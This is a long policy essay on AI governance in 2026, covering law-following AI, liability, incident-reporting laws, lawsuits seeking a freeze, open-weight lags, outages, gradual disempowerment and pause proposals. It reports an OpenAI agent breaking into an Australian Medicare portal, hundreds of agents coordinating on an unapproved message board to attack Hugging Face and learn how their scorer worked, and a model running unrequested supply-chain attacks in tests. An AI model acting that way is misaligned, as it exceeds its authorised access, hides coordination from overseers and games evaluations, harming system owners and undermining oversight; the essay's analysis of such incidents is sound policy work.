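*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting legal duties on AI agents themselves. An agent would serve its user loyally but refuse to break important laws, including core parts of criminal and constitutional law, even when ordered to. Programmers would not need to translate statutes into code, because current models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about high-stakes settings such as government, where officials might otherwise use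 AI agents to carry out orders that human staff would refuse.

The main difficulty is making the agent obey the law. An agent that ignores its developer's instructions may well ignore the criminal code too, so the proposal depends on progress on the alignment problem it is supposed to ease. Laws are also vague in places, and some depend on what a person intended. Still, an agent doesn't need to resolve hard cases to recognise that it shouldn't break into a government server.

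### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent did this on 18 June 2026, early on 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

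The agent found that it could run commands on the portal's server through the public reporting page, without a password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

The breach went unnoticed for up to 54 days. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs, but OpenAI waited at least another 29 days to report it. On 10 September it emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tips from the public. Staff there noticed the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

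Liability could have helped mainly before the breach, by giving OpenAI a reason to watch its agents more closely. Afterwards, Services Australia could have claimed little more than the cost of investigating and repairing the portal. The agency might have had a better negligence case than Weil expects most claimants to have, because it could name real-time monitoring as a precaution. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, OpenAI now monitors models this way during tests, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet in a way they should not. This allowed the company to warn New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours.

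Under Weil's formula, a court would also charge OpenAI for harm that might have happened. If it thought the test had a one-in-100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, it would add $10 million. Nobody could show that this probability was right to within a factor of ten.

An insurer or auditor could have required the alarm before the test began. They would only have had to check whether anyone was monitoring the model, without estimating how dangerous it was. That makes this requirement the most practical of the measures, although someone would have had to think of it beforehand.

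A reporting law could have shortened OpenAI's silence. With a limit of 72 hours from 12 August, Australia would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The limit would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, because OpenAI can't report a breach it hasn't found. It also would not have made staff at Services Australia read the inbox sooner.

An agent that followed the law could have prevented the breach. But OpenAI was evaluating this agent without its usual safeguards, so a rule limited to deployed systems would not have covered it. A useful rule would also have to apply to models in testing, where developers sometimes remove safeguards to find out what a model can do.

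Criminal law fits the case poorly because computer-crime offences generally require that a person intended to gain unauthorised access. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law and the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation doesn't prove the breach was legal, and several Australian experts called for a prosecution.

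OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Five weeks later the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the government's plans for a new AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not need to prove that anyone intended the harm.

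Little of this is law yet. The review told the government only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review created no new duty and set no start date. The government hopes to introduce legislation in 2027. OpenAI changed its conduct within weeks because of public embarrassment, but that does not oblige other companies to do the same.

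### What takes effect when

Some jurisdictions started earlier, and their rules arrive over several years.

| Measure | Main requirements | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California AB 316 | Defendants cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously | In force since 1 January 2026 |
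| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers register with the state and report safety incidents within 72 hours | Registration from November 2026; in force on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits of frontier developers | First audits 18 months after signing |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation, plus risk assessments for the most capable models | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
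| EU AI Act, new bans | No AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Risk management and human oversight, for example in hiring and medical devices | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Signed 29 September 2026; auditors due by the end of December and board reviews by 31 January 2027 |

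The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before it passed. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. An amending law, the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them by 16 and 12 months respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first of these duties will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission's proposal.

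New York's dates come from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) and WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). A short deadline helps only if the law covers the right incidents. California's SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so this provision would not have covered the Medicare breach.

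Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord with President Trump. The accord is much quicker than the statutes, but no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). A company that dislikes its auditor's findings could leave the accord, but a developer in Illinois will not be able to opt out of SB 315.

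### Four and a half doublings

The research organisation METR measures AI progress by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes successfully half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that this task length doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double about 4.5 times in the 18 months between the signing of SB 315 and its first audits, an increase of about 23 times. If a model could manage tasks of two working days at the signing, its successors might manage tasks of about nine working weeks by the first audits.

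The figure suggests that auditors will examine models very different from the ones legislators knew about. A model can take on longer tasks without becoming more likely to cause harm, so the figure does not mean that AI will be 23 times as dangerous. It also depends on the trend continuing. At the seven-month doubling time that METR measured for 2019 to 2025, there would be only 2.6 doublings, or about a sixfold increase. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so it may be impossible to confirm the nine weeks.

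Some parts of a law go out of date faster than others. A statute that listed particular tests could be out of date before the first audit, but a duty to monitor AI agents and show auditors the records would still make sense for a much stronger model. Legislators can write the lasting duties into the statute and let a regulator update the tests. Developers may also start preparing as soon as a law passes, so some of the benefit can come before audits begin.

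### Asking a court to stop five companies

Some campaigners do not want to wait for legislators. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco Superior Court. They want an immediate injunction forbidding the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their most capable current model, Athrappully reports. The companies could keep selling what they already have.

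The groups rely on Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unfair competition. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and violating the state's policies on safe AI and on unauthorised access to computers. Because of AB 316, the companies cannot defend themselves by saying that their agents acted on their own.

Private plaintiffs can use this law only if the unfair practice has cost them money or property. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023, though money spent on the lawsuit itself does not count.

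To get an order before trial, the groups would also have to show that they are likely to win and that waiting would do more harm than stopping the companies. They can point to break-ins that have already happened, and to Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". But the order would cover models that do not exist yet, and a judge could accept everything in the complaint about past models and still doubt that the next one will cause a disaster. California judges normally require whoever obtains such an order to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. For these five companies, those losses could run to billions of dollars, which four nonprofits would struggle to guarantee.

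The judge would then have to define "more capable". A new model might write better code than the old one but do worse at biology, and an update that made a model better at resisting hackers might count as a forbidden improvement. Someone with technical skill would have to inspect the companies' training runs. Even a perfectly enforced order would bind only these five companies, leaving every other developer free to catch up.

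Courts have heard similar requests. A class action in 2023 asked for a temporary freeze on OpenAI's products, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. In 2025 a Hawaii resident sued to keep ChatGPT out of his state until OpenAI adopted the safety measures it had called for. The company called AI regulation a "political question" for Congress and the president, he recalls in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. The five companies may well make the same argument, and a judge may be reluctant to settle national policy in an unfair competition case.

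In September, Florida asked a judge for a narrower order that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. That order would be easier to write because the judge would not have to rank models by capability. It would also be easier to justify because OpenAI could continue developing models once it accepted oversight. The motion was still pending when the nonprofits sued.

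## When adaptation comes too late

The nonprofits that sued in San Francisco want a judge to act before the next models exist, because they doubt that anyone could repair the damage afterwards. Societies did repair much of the damage from cars. Early crashes showed what more traffic would bring, and each killed only a few people. Governments had decades to make roads safer, and they answered to voters who used them.

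Adapting to AI depends on the same conditions. People need a warning before the worst harm, they have to survive the first serious failures, and their defences have to be ready in time. The institutions that make corrections also have to stay under human influence. If any condition fails, AI could do lasting harm even if it spreads through the economy as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

### Warnings and first failures

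The attack on Hugging Face showed how well one company could detect and recover from a serious failure. OpenAI's agents attacked from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, a week after the attack ended and four days after the public learned of it.

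There had been a lot of activity to notice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks their main aim was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

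OpenAI did badly at detection but better at recovery, since it contained the agents and the attack caused little economic damage. The recovery may be weak evidence about harder cases, because these agents were trying to understand a test. A swarm trying to spread or hide would have had a week's head start.

Supporters of adaptation can still count the incident in their favour, because it became public and OpenAI afterwards paused some of its training. But a near miss is useful only if somebody finds it. The Medicare breach, which came more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, went unnoticed for up to 54 days. A near miss also helps mainly with preventing similar failures. Software agents breaking out of a test is little evidence of whether a criminal could use AI to start an epidemic, and the first clear sign that one could might be people falling ill.

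Whether people survive a first failure depends on what they can still do once it has begun. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from cases in which it would be impossible. In the first kind of case, people would need emergency plans. For accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for anyone to supervise, Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading. If a system resists, officials would start by isolating some machines, then shut down networks and, in the worst case, the power supply. They would also have to eliminate the threat before switching everything back on, because a hidden copy could start running again.

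An emergency plan can't help once control is impossible to regain, so the preparation has to come first. Gruetzemacher suggests physical switches that let people shut down energy infrastructure quickly, and hardware that requires autonomous systems to obtain authorisation. Such measures could make an otherwise unrecoverable failure recoverable, though with heavy losses. He also wants reserves of food and medicine, partly because officials will hesitate to cut the power if they expect the blackout to kill people. He considers these measures easier to achieve politically than a pause.

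His distinction is useful because it defines what resilience would have to accomplish. But he leaves detection outside his framework, and a circuit breaker can trip only after someone or something has recognised the danger. OpenAI's failure in July was a failure of detection.

### The adaptation buffer

Many dangerous capabilities start out expensive and rare, which gives defenders some time. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this time an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. *Helen Toner*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, describes the buffer as society's chance to adapt after developers first demonstrate a capability, typically at high cost, and before it spreads.

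She would rather use the buffer well than rely on nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain a dangerous capability. A buffer has to last only until the defenders are ready, while nonproliferation has to go on indefinitely. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that keeping nuclear weapons scarce has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

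Whether they will be ready in time is a matter of subtraction. Let D be the number of months defenders need and B the number of months before the capability becomes widely available, both counted from its first demonstration. The period of exposure is then

E = D − B,

or zero if B is larger than D. D has to cover the whole cycle that Bernardi and colleagues describe, from identifying the risk to checking that the response works. A hospital that takes five months to notice a danger and seven to install new equipment has a D of 12.

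It is reasonable to say the buffer ends when someone releases an open-weight model with the capability. After that, the developer can't block misuse the way it can with a model it hosts, because people have already downloaded the parameters. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. The average gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

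The lag may be longer for cyberattacks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months for cyber tasks.

Suppose a hospital system needs 12 months to replace its old machines, separate its networks and train its staff. With a lag of four months, attackers have the new capability for eight months before the hospital system's defences are finished. A lag of seven months reduces that to five. The table starts from the four-month lag and shows what happens if the developer shares the capability only with trusted defenders for three months, if a government pays for a faster upgrade, or if both happen.

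| Case | Months defenders need (D) | Months until wide availability (B) | Months of exposure (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special measures | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Restricted release | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Faster upgrade | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 8 | 7 | 1 |

Restricting the release lengthens B, and resilience shortens D. The two approaches therefore work together, although people often argue as if a government had to choose between them.

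The table favors restricted release by assuming that holding back the closed model for three months also delays its open-weight competitors by three months. This could happen if they learn from the closed model's answers, but a competitor that makes the same advance independently would lose no time. On the other hand, B can be shorter than four months if the developer sells the model to everyone at once, because a criminal who can get around its safeguards doesn't need to wait for an open-weight version.

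The lag is also uncertain. *How far behind are open models* compares public with private benchmarks and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones show. If so, B could be nearly eight months and the hospital's exposure only a little over four. But the private testers may have run the open models through outside providers whose versions perform worse, which would exaggerate the gap.

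An institution that adapts late may still escape attack. If an unprepared hospital has a 2% chance of a serious break-in each month, the chance over eight months is about 15%. Among 1,000 such hospitals, roughly 150 would suffer one, compared with 20 if the exposure lasted a month. People could die as a result, but the country would survive and could learn from the break-ins. Eight months of exposure to a pathogen that could cause a pandemic would be much harder to accept, because one successful attacker might be enough to start one.

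The calculation also has to start again with each new capability. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK institute estimates that METR's task length, at an 80% success rate, doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would increase sevenfold during the hospital's upgrade. An upgrade designed for one attack could be out of date by the time the hospital finishes it. Offline backups are a better investment because they help the hospital recover from many kinds of attack.

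### What attackers can already do

The UK AI Security Institute also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. The test ran entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's filters for blocking help with cyberattacks switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or suppliers they rely on. The targets were outside its assignment, and nobody had asked it to attack them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did the same in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

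Astra's rate was more than four and a half times as high, but some of that gap may reflect a greater willingness to stray from its task rather than greater skill at attacking. Only skill matters for criminal misuse, since a criminal can order the attack himself, but both matter for loss of control. The test also did not measure how often the public version would succeed on a real network, where OpenAI's filters would be on and somebody might notice the attack.

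OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026. If open-weight models follow four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, one with similar abilities will be available between January and April 2027, and its users will be able to remove any safeguards. A hospital that started a 12-month upgrade on the day of Astra's release will finish in September 2027.

Attackers are already using models weaker than Astra. The FBI warned in November that criminals and state-aligned hackers had used ARTEX, an open-source platform built on language models, in attacks around the world since at least August. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) also reports Google's warning that attackers now use AI to study software updates, identify the flaw each one repairs, and build an attack on it without human involvement. If Google is right, users must install each repair before attackers can use it to find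 and exploit the flaw.

### The outages of November 2026

Defenders have to install these repairs quickly, and quick repairs can cause new failures. This became a national issue in the United States in November, when several large networks failed within a week. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) collects most of the official explanations. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, starts the series a day earlier than ABC does, with a Microsoft failure.

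| Date | What failed | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft email | A hidden defect, after a network upgrade |
| 13 November | Flights nationwide | A faulty router installation |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase banking | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines crew applications | An unspecified technology issue |
| 17 November | Apple Pay, the App Store and iCloud | An internal update |
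| 17 November | Marriott's website and app sign-in | An unspecified technical issue |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance |

Many people suspected an attack by hackers or AI agents. Officials told Congress on 18 November that they had no evidence of one and saw no sign that hostile states were exploiting the disruption (Starks, 2026, *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*). Marcus Rogers, a forensics expert at Purdue University, told the Los Angeles Times that the companies' statements made little sense, and asked how they could know it was not a cyberattack if they did not yet know the cause.

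The flight stoppage lasted from about 3:30 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. and affected 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft between airports, according to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. WPXI's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* reports testimony by Bryan Bedford, head of the Federal Aviation Administration, that a technician in Arkansas was connecting a router to a fibre-optic line with an undiscovered fault. The technician forced the installation through, and a backup copper line then flooded the network with messages. The transportation secretary blamed a misconfigured router, and the contractor L3Harris blamed two incompatible types of router. The accounts differ in detail, but none involves AI.

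AI played a part in the NSA outage, though as a tool for defence. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the outage to patches for a flaw that researchers had found with heavy help from AI. None of the other outages was publicly and explicitly linked to AI, and Microsoft expressly denied a link.

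The evidence for the other outages is weaker. Three unnamed people told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA, in private talks with members of Congress, had blamed rushed repairs of flaws found by AI. Stanciuc repeats the report but could not verify it. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also blames the rush to patch for the series of outages. But in WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages*, he attributed the flight stoppage to the work on fibre-optic lines instead. Clayton thought the timing was a coincidence.

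So AI probably contributed to one outage by finding a flaw that the NSA then had to repair, and it may have contributed to others the same way. It is not known to have attacked any of these networks.

Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October, compared with about 170 a year earlier. In The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age* (2026), one security executive says that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. According to the same article, 100,000 vulnerabilities were publicly disclosed in 2026, and attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. Patches for most of the others could perhaps have waited for proper tests, but repair teams can't be sure in advance which flaws attackers will choose.

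This limits how far a hospital can shorten D. Money for more staff and spare equipment can speed up an upgrade safely. Skipping the tests also speeds it up, but the upgrade itself may then shut down the hospital's systems.

Mother Jones reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which could help, has also lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration, and that in the spring the administration proposed cutting its programmes by $700 million. Warner expects more outages while companies catch up, and then safer systems. That seems plausible for companies such as Microsoft and JPMorgan, but less so for a small hospital that relied on the agency for advice.

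### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) argues that defences can arrive in time and still leave people worse off if the institutions running them stop serving the public. The paper describes how this could happen without an attack, a rebellious AI or any single bad decision.

People influence institutions partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot work without them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that treats its people badly enough may face strikes, lost revenue, or soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions keep serving human interests in large part because of this dependence, and that AI could remove it.

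The process starts when a company replaces some employees with AI because it is cheaper, and its competitors have to follow or lose customers. Wages then make up a smaller share of national income, so governments rely more on taxes from companies that own AI. If a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's earnings and spending, a long general strike could bankrupt it. If AI companies paid that 80% instead, the government could survive the strike, but it would be afraid to offend the companies.

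People would normally respond to such a loss of economic power through politics. But the companies could use their wealth to influence legislation, and AI systems might by then produce much of the news and entertainment that shapes what voters want. Losing influence in one area would make it harder to regain it in another. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could eventually lose the ability to reverse the process.

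States that depend on oil revenue offer a rough comparison. Many of them tax their citizens little and give them little say in government. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of revenue. Neither example is conclusive, because even the richest oil state still needs people to staff its schools, police and army.

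Narayanan and Kapoor have several replies. In their 2025 essay, they expect that human work will change but still be needed, and that a growing share of jobs will consist of controlling AI systems. They also think businesses have a strong reason to keep control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. If AI spreads slowly, voters would have years to adjust taxes, labour law and social insurance as the economy changes. Narayanan and Kapoor also see the concentration of AI in a few hands as a danger in itself, which is one reason they oppose licences.

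They could add that political rights do not depend on economic usefulness. Retired people produce little for the market, yet they vote in large numbers and governments protect their pensions. This is a good objection to any claim that people who stop working must lose their influence. It is weaker if nearly everyone stops working, because pensioners today live among workers who expect to retire themselves and whose taxes the government needs.

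The reply about control depends on what supervisors can check. An official who reads an AI system's recommendation, understands it and sometimes rejects it has real influence. If the official approves 500 recommendations a day without time to examine them, the job still exists, but the AI system makes the decisions. Businesses would notice if this caused expensive errors, but they would have less reason to object if the decisions were profitable and the harm fell on the public.

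Economic data so far show little sign of this process, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the present. But gradual disempowerment might not produce a clear warning, because each step could look like an ordinary improvement in efficiency. Gruetzemacher classes it as an accidental loss of control, the kind he would address with automatic circuit breakers. It's hard to see what would trigger one, since no single dismissal or software purchase marks the point where people lose control.

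A pause in training would not stop companies from replacing people with the models they already have. But it would limit how many jobs AI could do and so give legislators more time. They would still have to use that time to decide, for example, which government decisions a person must make and how to tax companies that employ very few people.

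## What a pause, a moratorium and a halt would stop

Politicians and campaigners use the word "pause" for bans on training AI, on deploying it and on AI research. A ban on deployment, unlike a ban on training, could keep companies from replacing staff with the models they already have. A ban on research could affect people who never train a large model.

Stops differ in what activity they cover, who must obey, what triggers them, how long they last and what ends them. A laboratory that has to stop training for six months can keep its staff and plan to resume afterwards. If it has to wait until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, it may have to cancel its data centres, because nobody knows when they will agree.

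### The proposals compared

The open letter of March 2023 and the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 were short appeals. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, described what a ban could look like as a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts both large training runs and dangerous research.

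Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced their bill in September 2026. Its one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban and a temporary stop, so the bill has two rows in the table. Amodei's principles of 30 November also have two, because his waiting period works differently from his rule on safeguards. The last row covers the limits that Altman and Brockman proposed for OpenAI the same day.

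| Proposal | Activity | Who must obey | Trigger | Duration | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | None; starts at once | At least six months | Time |
| 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | Everyone | None; starts at once | No fixed end | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support |
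| MIRI researchers' agreement | Training above 10²⁴ operations; research towards superintelligence | Member countries, with pressure on the rest | Entry into force | Possibly decades | Conditions including consensus that alignment methods work |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Any person or entity | Enactment | Permanent | Nothing |
| Sanders–Casar "pause" | Advanced AI development | Any person or entity | Enactment | No fixed end | A working federal agency with clear rules and model reviews |
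| Amodei's waiting period | Using a new model to help build its successors | Frontier developers | A new, more capable model | 60 to 90 days | Time |
| Amodei's rule on safeguards | Training or deploying more capable models | Frontier developers | Capability above a limit without matching safeguards | No fixed end | Adequate safeguards |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Passing capability thresholds; exceeding people by too much | Frontier developers | Reaching a threshold | No fixed end | Proof of adequate safeguards; the limits can rise over time |

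Only the 2023 letter was a call for a pause in the strict sense. Its signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The 2025 statement, the MIRI researchers' agreement and the measure that Sanders and Casar call a pause are all proposals for a halt.

### Where to draw the line

Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Their upper limit is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ operations at which the FRONTIER Act would begin to apply. A cluster of 30,000 AI chips would pass the 10²⁴ limit in about a day. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so people could keep using these models but could not train new ones with as many operations. Scher and colleagues choose a low limit because nobody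 knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think a limit set too high would do far more damage than one set too low.

Such a limit would not stop progress by itself. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that better data and algorithms would continue to improve models below the limit. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of ability each year, a run of 10²⁴ operations would match today's runs of 10²⁶ in under seven years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or that would make the agreement harder to verify. This is probably the most intrusive part of their plan, and inspectors would find banned research harder to detect than a data centre.

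Sanders and Casar define the forbidden system by what it can do, so better methods would not get around the ban, but its scope depends on how those abilities are worded. Their one-page summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems that developers could easily modify to do so. Their press release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, describes AI that "exceeds" people across "most domains". Existing models can match many people at translation, programming and exam questions, so a court might find that the summary's wording covers products on sale today, though it probably would not find this under the press release's wording. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, whatever else it can do.

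A company would have strong reasons to want this settled beforehand, because the bill's penalties include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what its sponsors call the corporate death penalty. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains the latter as a legal action that permanently dissolves the company.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would have developers give up systems that are autonomous, general and highly capable all at once, and build "tool AI" instead. A chess program is highly capable but only plays chess. A driverless car acts on its own but only drives, and a chatbot that waits for the next question can be general without much autonomy. Developers could keep improving all of these as long as they did not combine the three properties. Joe Carlsmith describes the proposal in an essay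 on capability restraint, his term for steering, slowing or stopping AI development for safety.

Aguirre's plan would keep many of the benefits that people fear losing in a halt. Hospitals could still get better programs for reading scans, and chemists could get programs that propose drugs. Carlsmith likes the idea of steering development towards safer kinds of AI, but suspects that the plan would sacrifice more of AI's benefits than its supporters hope. That seems likely for office work, where much of an agent's commercial value comes from finishing a varied project without supervision. Medicine would lose less, because doctors want to check the results anyway.

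### Forbidding progress and approving it

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, distinguishes between restraint by one developer and restraint that several accept together. A company four months ahead of its rivals can spend up to four months on safety without falling behind, which he calls "burning a lead". It can also drop out of the race and publish safety research for everyone. A company can do either without anyone's consent, but its rivals can still build the systems it feared. He therefore thinks collective restraint is necessary. He is more hopeful about national regulation than about a worldwide agreement, because national governments already exist.

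Carlsmith also distinguishes forbidding further progress ("red-lighting") from approving the next step once developers show that it is safe ("greenlighting"). Many proposals for a halt focus on the ban and leave approval for later. He thinks this is usually a mistake, partly because he doubts that governments could hold a ban for decades. Leaders change, countries pull out, and research on algorithms is hard to police. If the ban will end eventually, the most important thing is how much people learn about alignment before then, and he thinks they will learn it mainly by working with actual AI systems, including ones that do alignment research themselves.

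People who expect no alignment method to work on present kinds of AI can reasonably object that research on such methods might also make AI more capable. They would rather abandon advanced AI or first find ways to enhance human researchers. Carlsmith accepts that a simple ban could be worthwhile if further progress were dangerous enough and anything more complicated proved unworkable.

He would prefer a series of approvals to one long pause. Each new level of capability would have its own safety standard, which regulators could adjust if, for example, an unapproved project was catching up. The Sanders–Casar bill would move towards such a system after its initial stop. Developers of advanced AI would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Superintelligence would never be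 eligible for approval.

### Why pacing is not a pause

Amodei's five principles would leave most AI development legal. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks of models they train or use internally as well as those they release, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies. The remaining principles are a waiting period and a rule on safeguards. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws, and people could still sue a company that obeyed every rule.

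The waiting period stops only one use of one model. During the wait, the company could still sell the new model if it had passed its tests, and could continue research with older ones. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei likens the wait to a "control rod". Control rods in a nuclear reactor absorb neutrons, so they can slow the chain reaction without ending it.

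A simple calculation shows how the wait would work. Let T be the months researchers need to build the next model once they can use the current one, and W the length of the wait in months. The number of generations a year is then

12 / (T + W).

| Months needed with the current model's help (T) | No wait | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
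| Almost none | No limit | 6 | 4 |

A required wait between new models would hardly affect a company that takes a year to develop each one, especially since its older models can do some of the work in the meantime. The rule would have the most effect if AI began to build each of its successors in weeks. Even then, it would limit only the number of generations, and each could be a larger step than the last. Regulators would also need to define what counts as a new model, because a company could otherwise call a successor an update and skip the wait.

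Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, who calls the waiting periods "too fast" and says that nothing Amodei proposes would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. The table supports his point about the waiting periods, since a company could go from one generation a year to three without breaking the law. Yoon's criticism seems too strong for the rule on safeguards, which could stop a company's training for years if its safeguards did not improve. In that case, Amodei's law would produce a halt even though he rejects one. Under his law, a laboratory would stop only after reaching a limit without adequate safeguards, whereas the Sanders–Casar bill would stop every laboratory at once.

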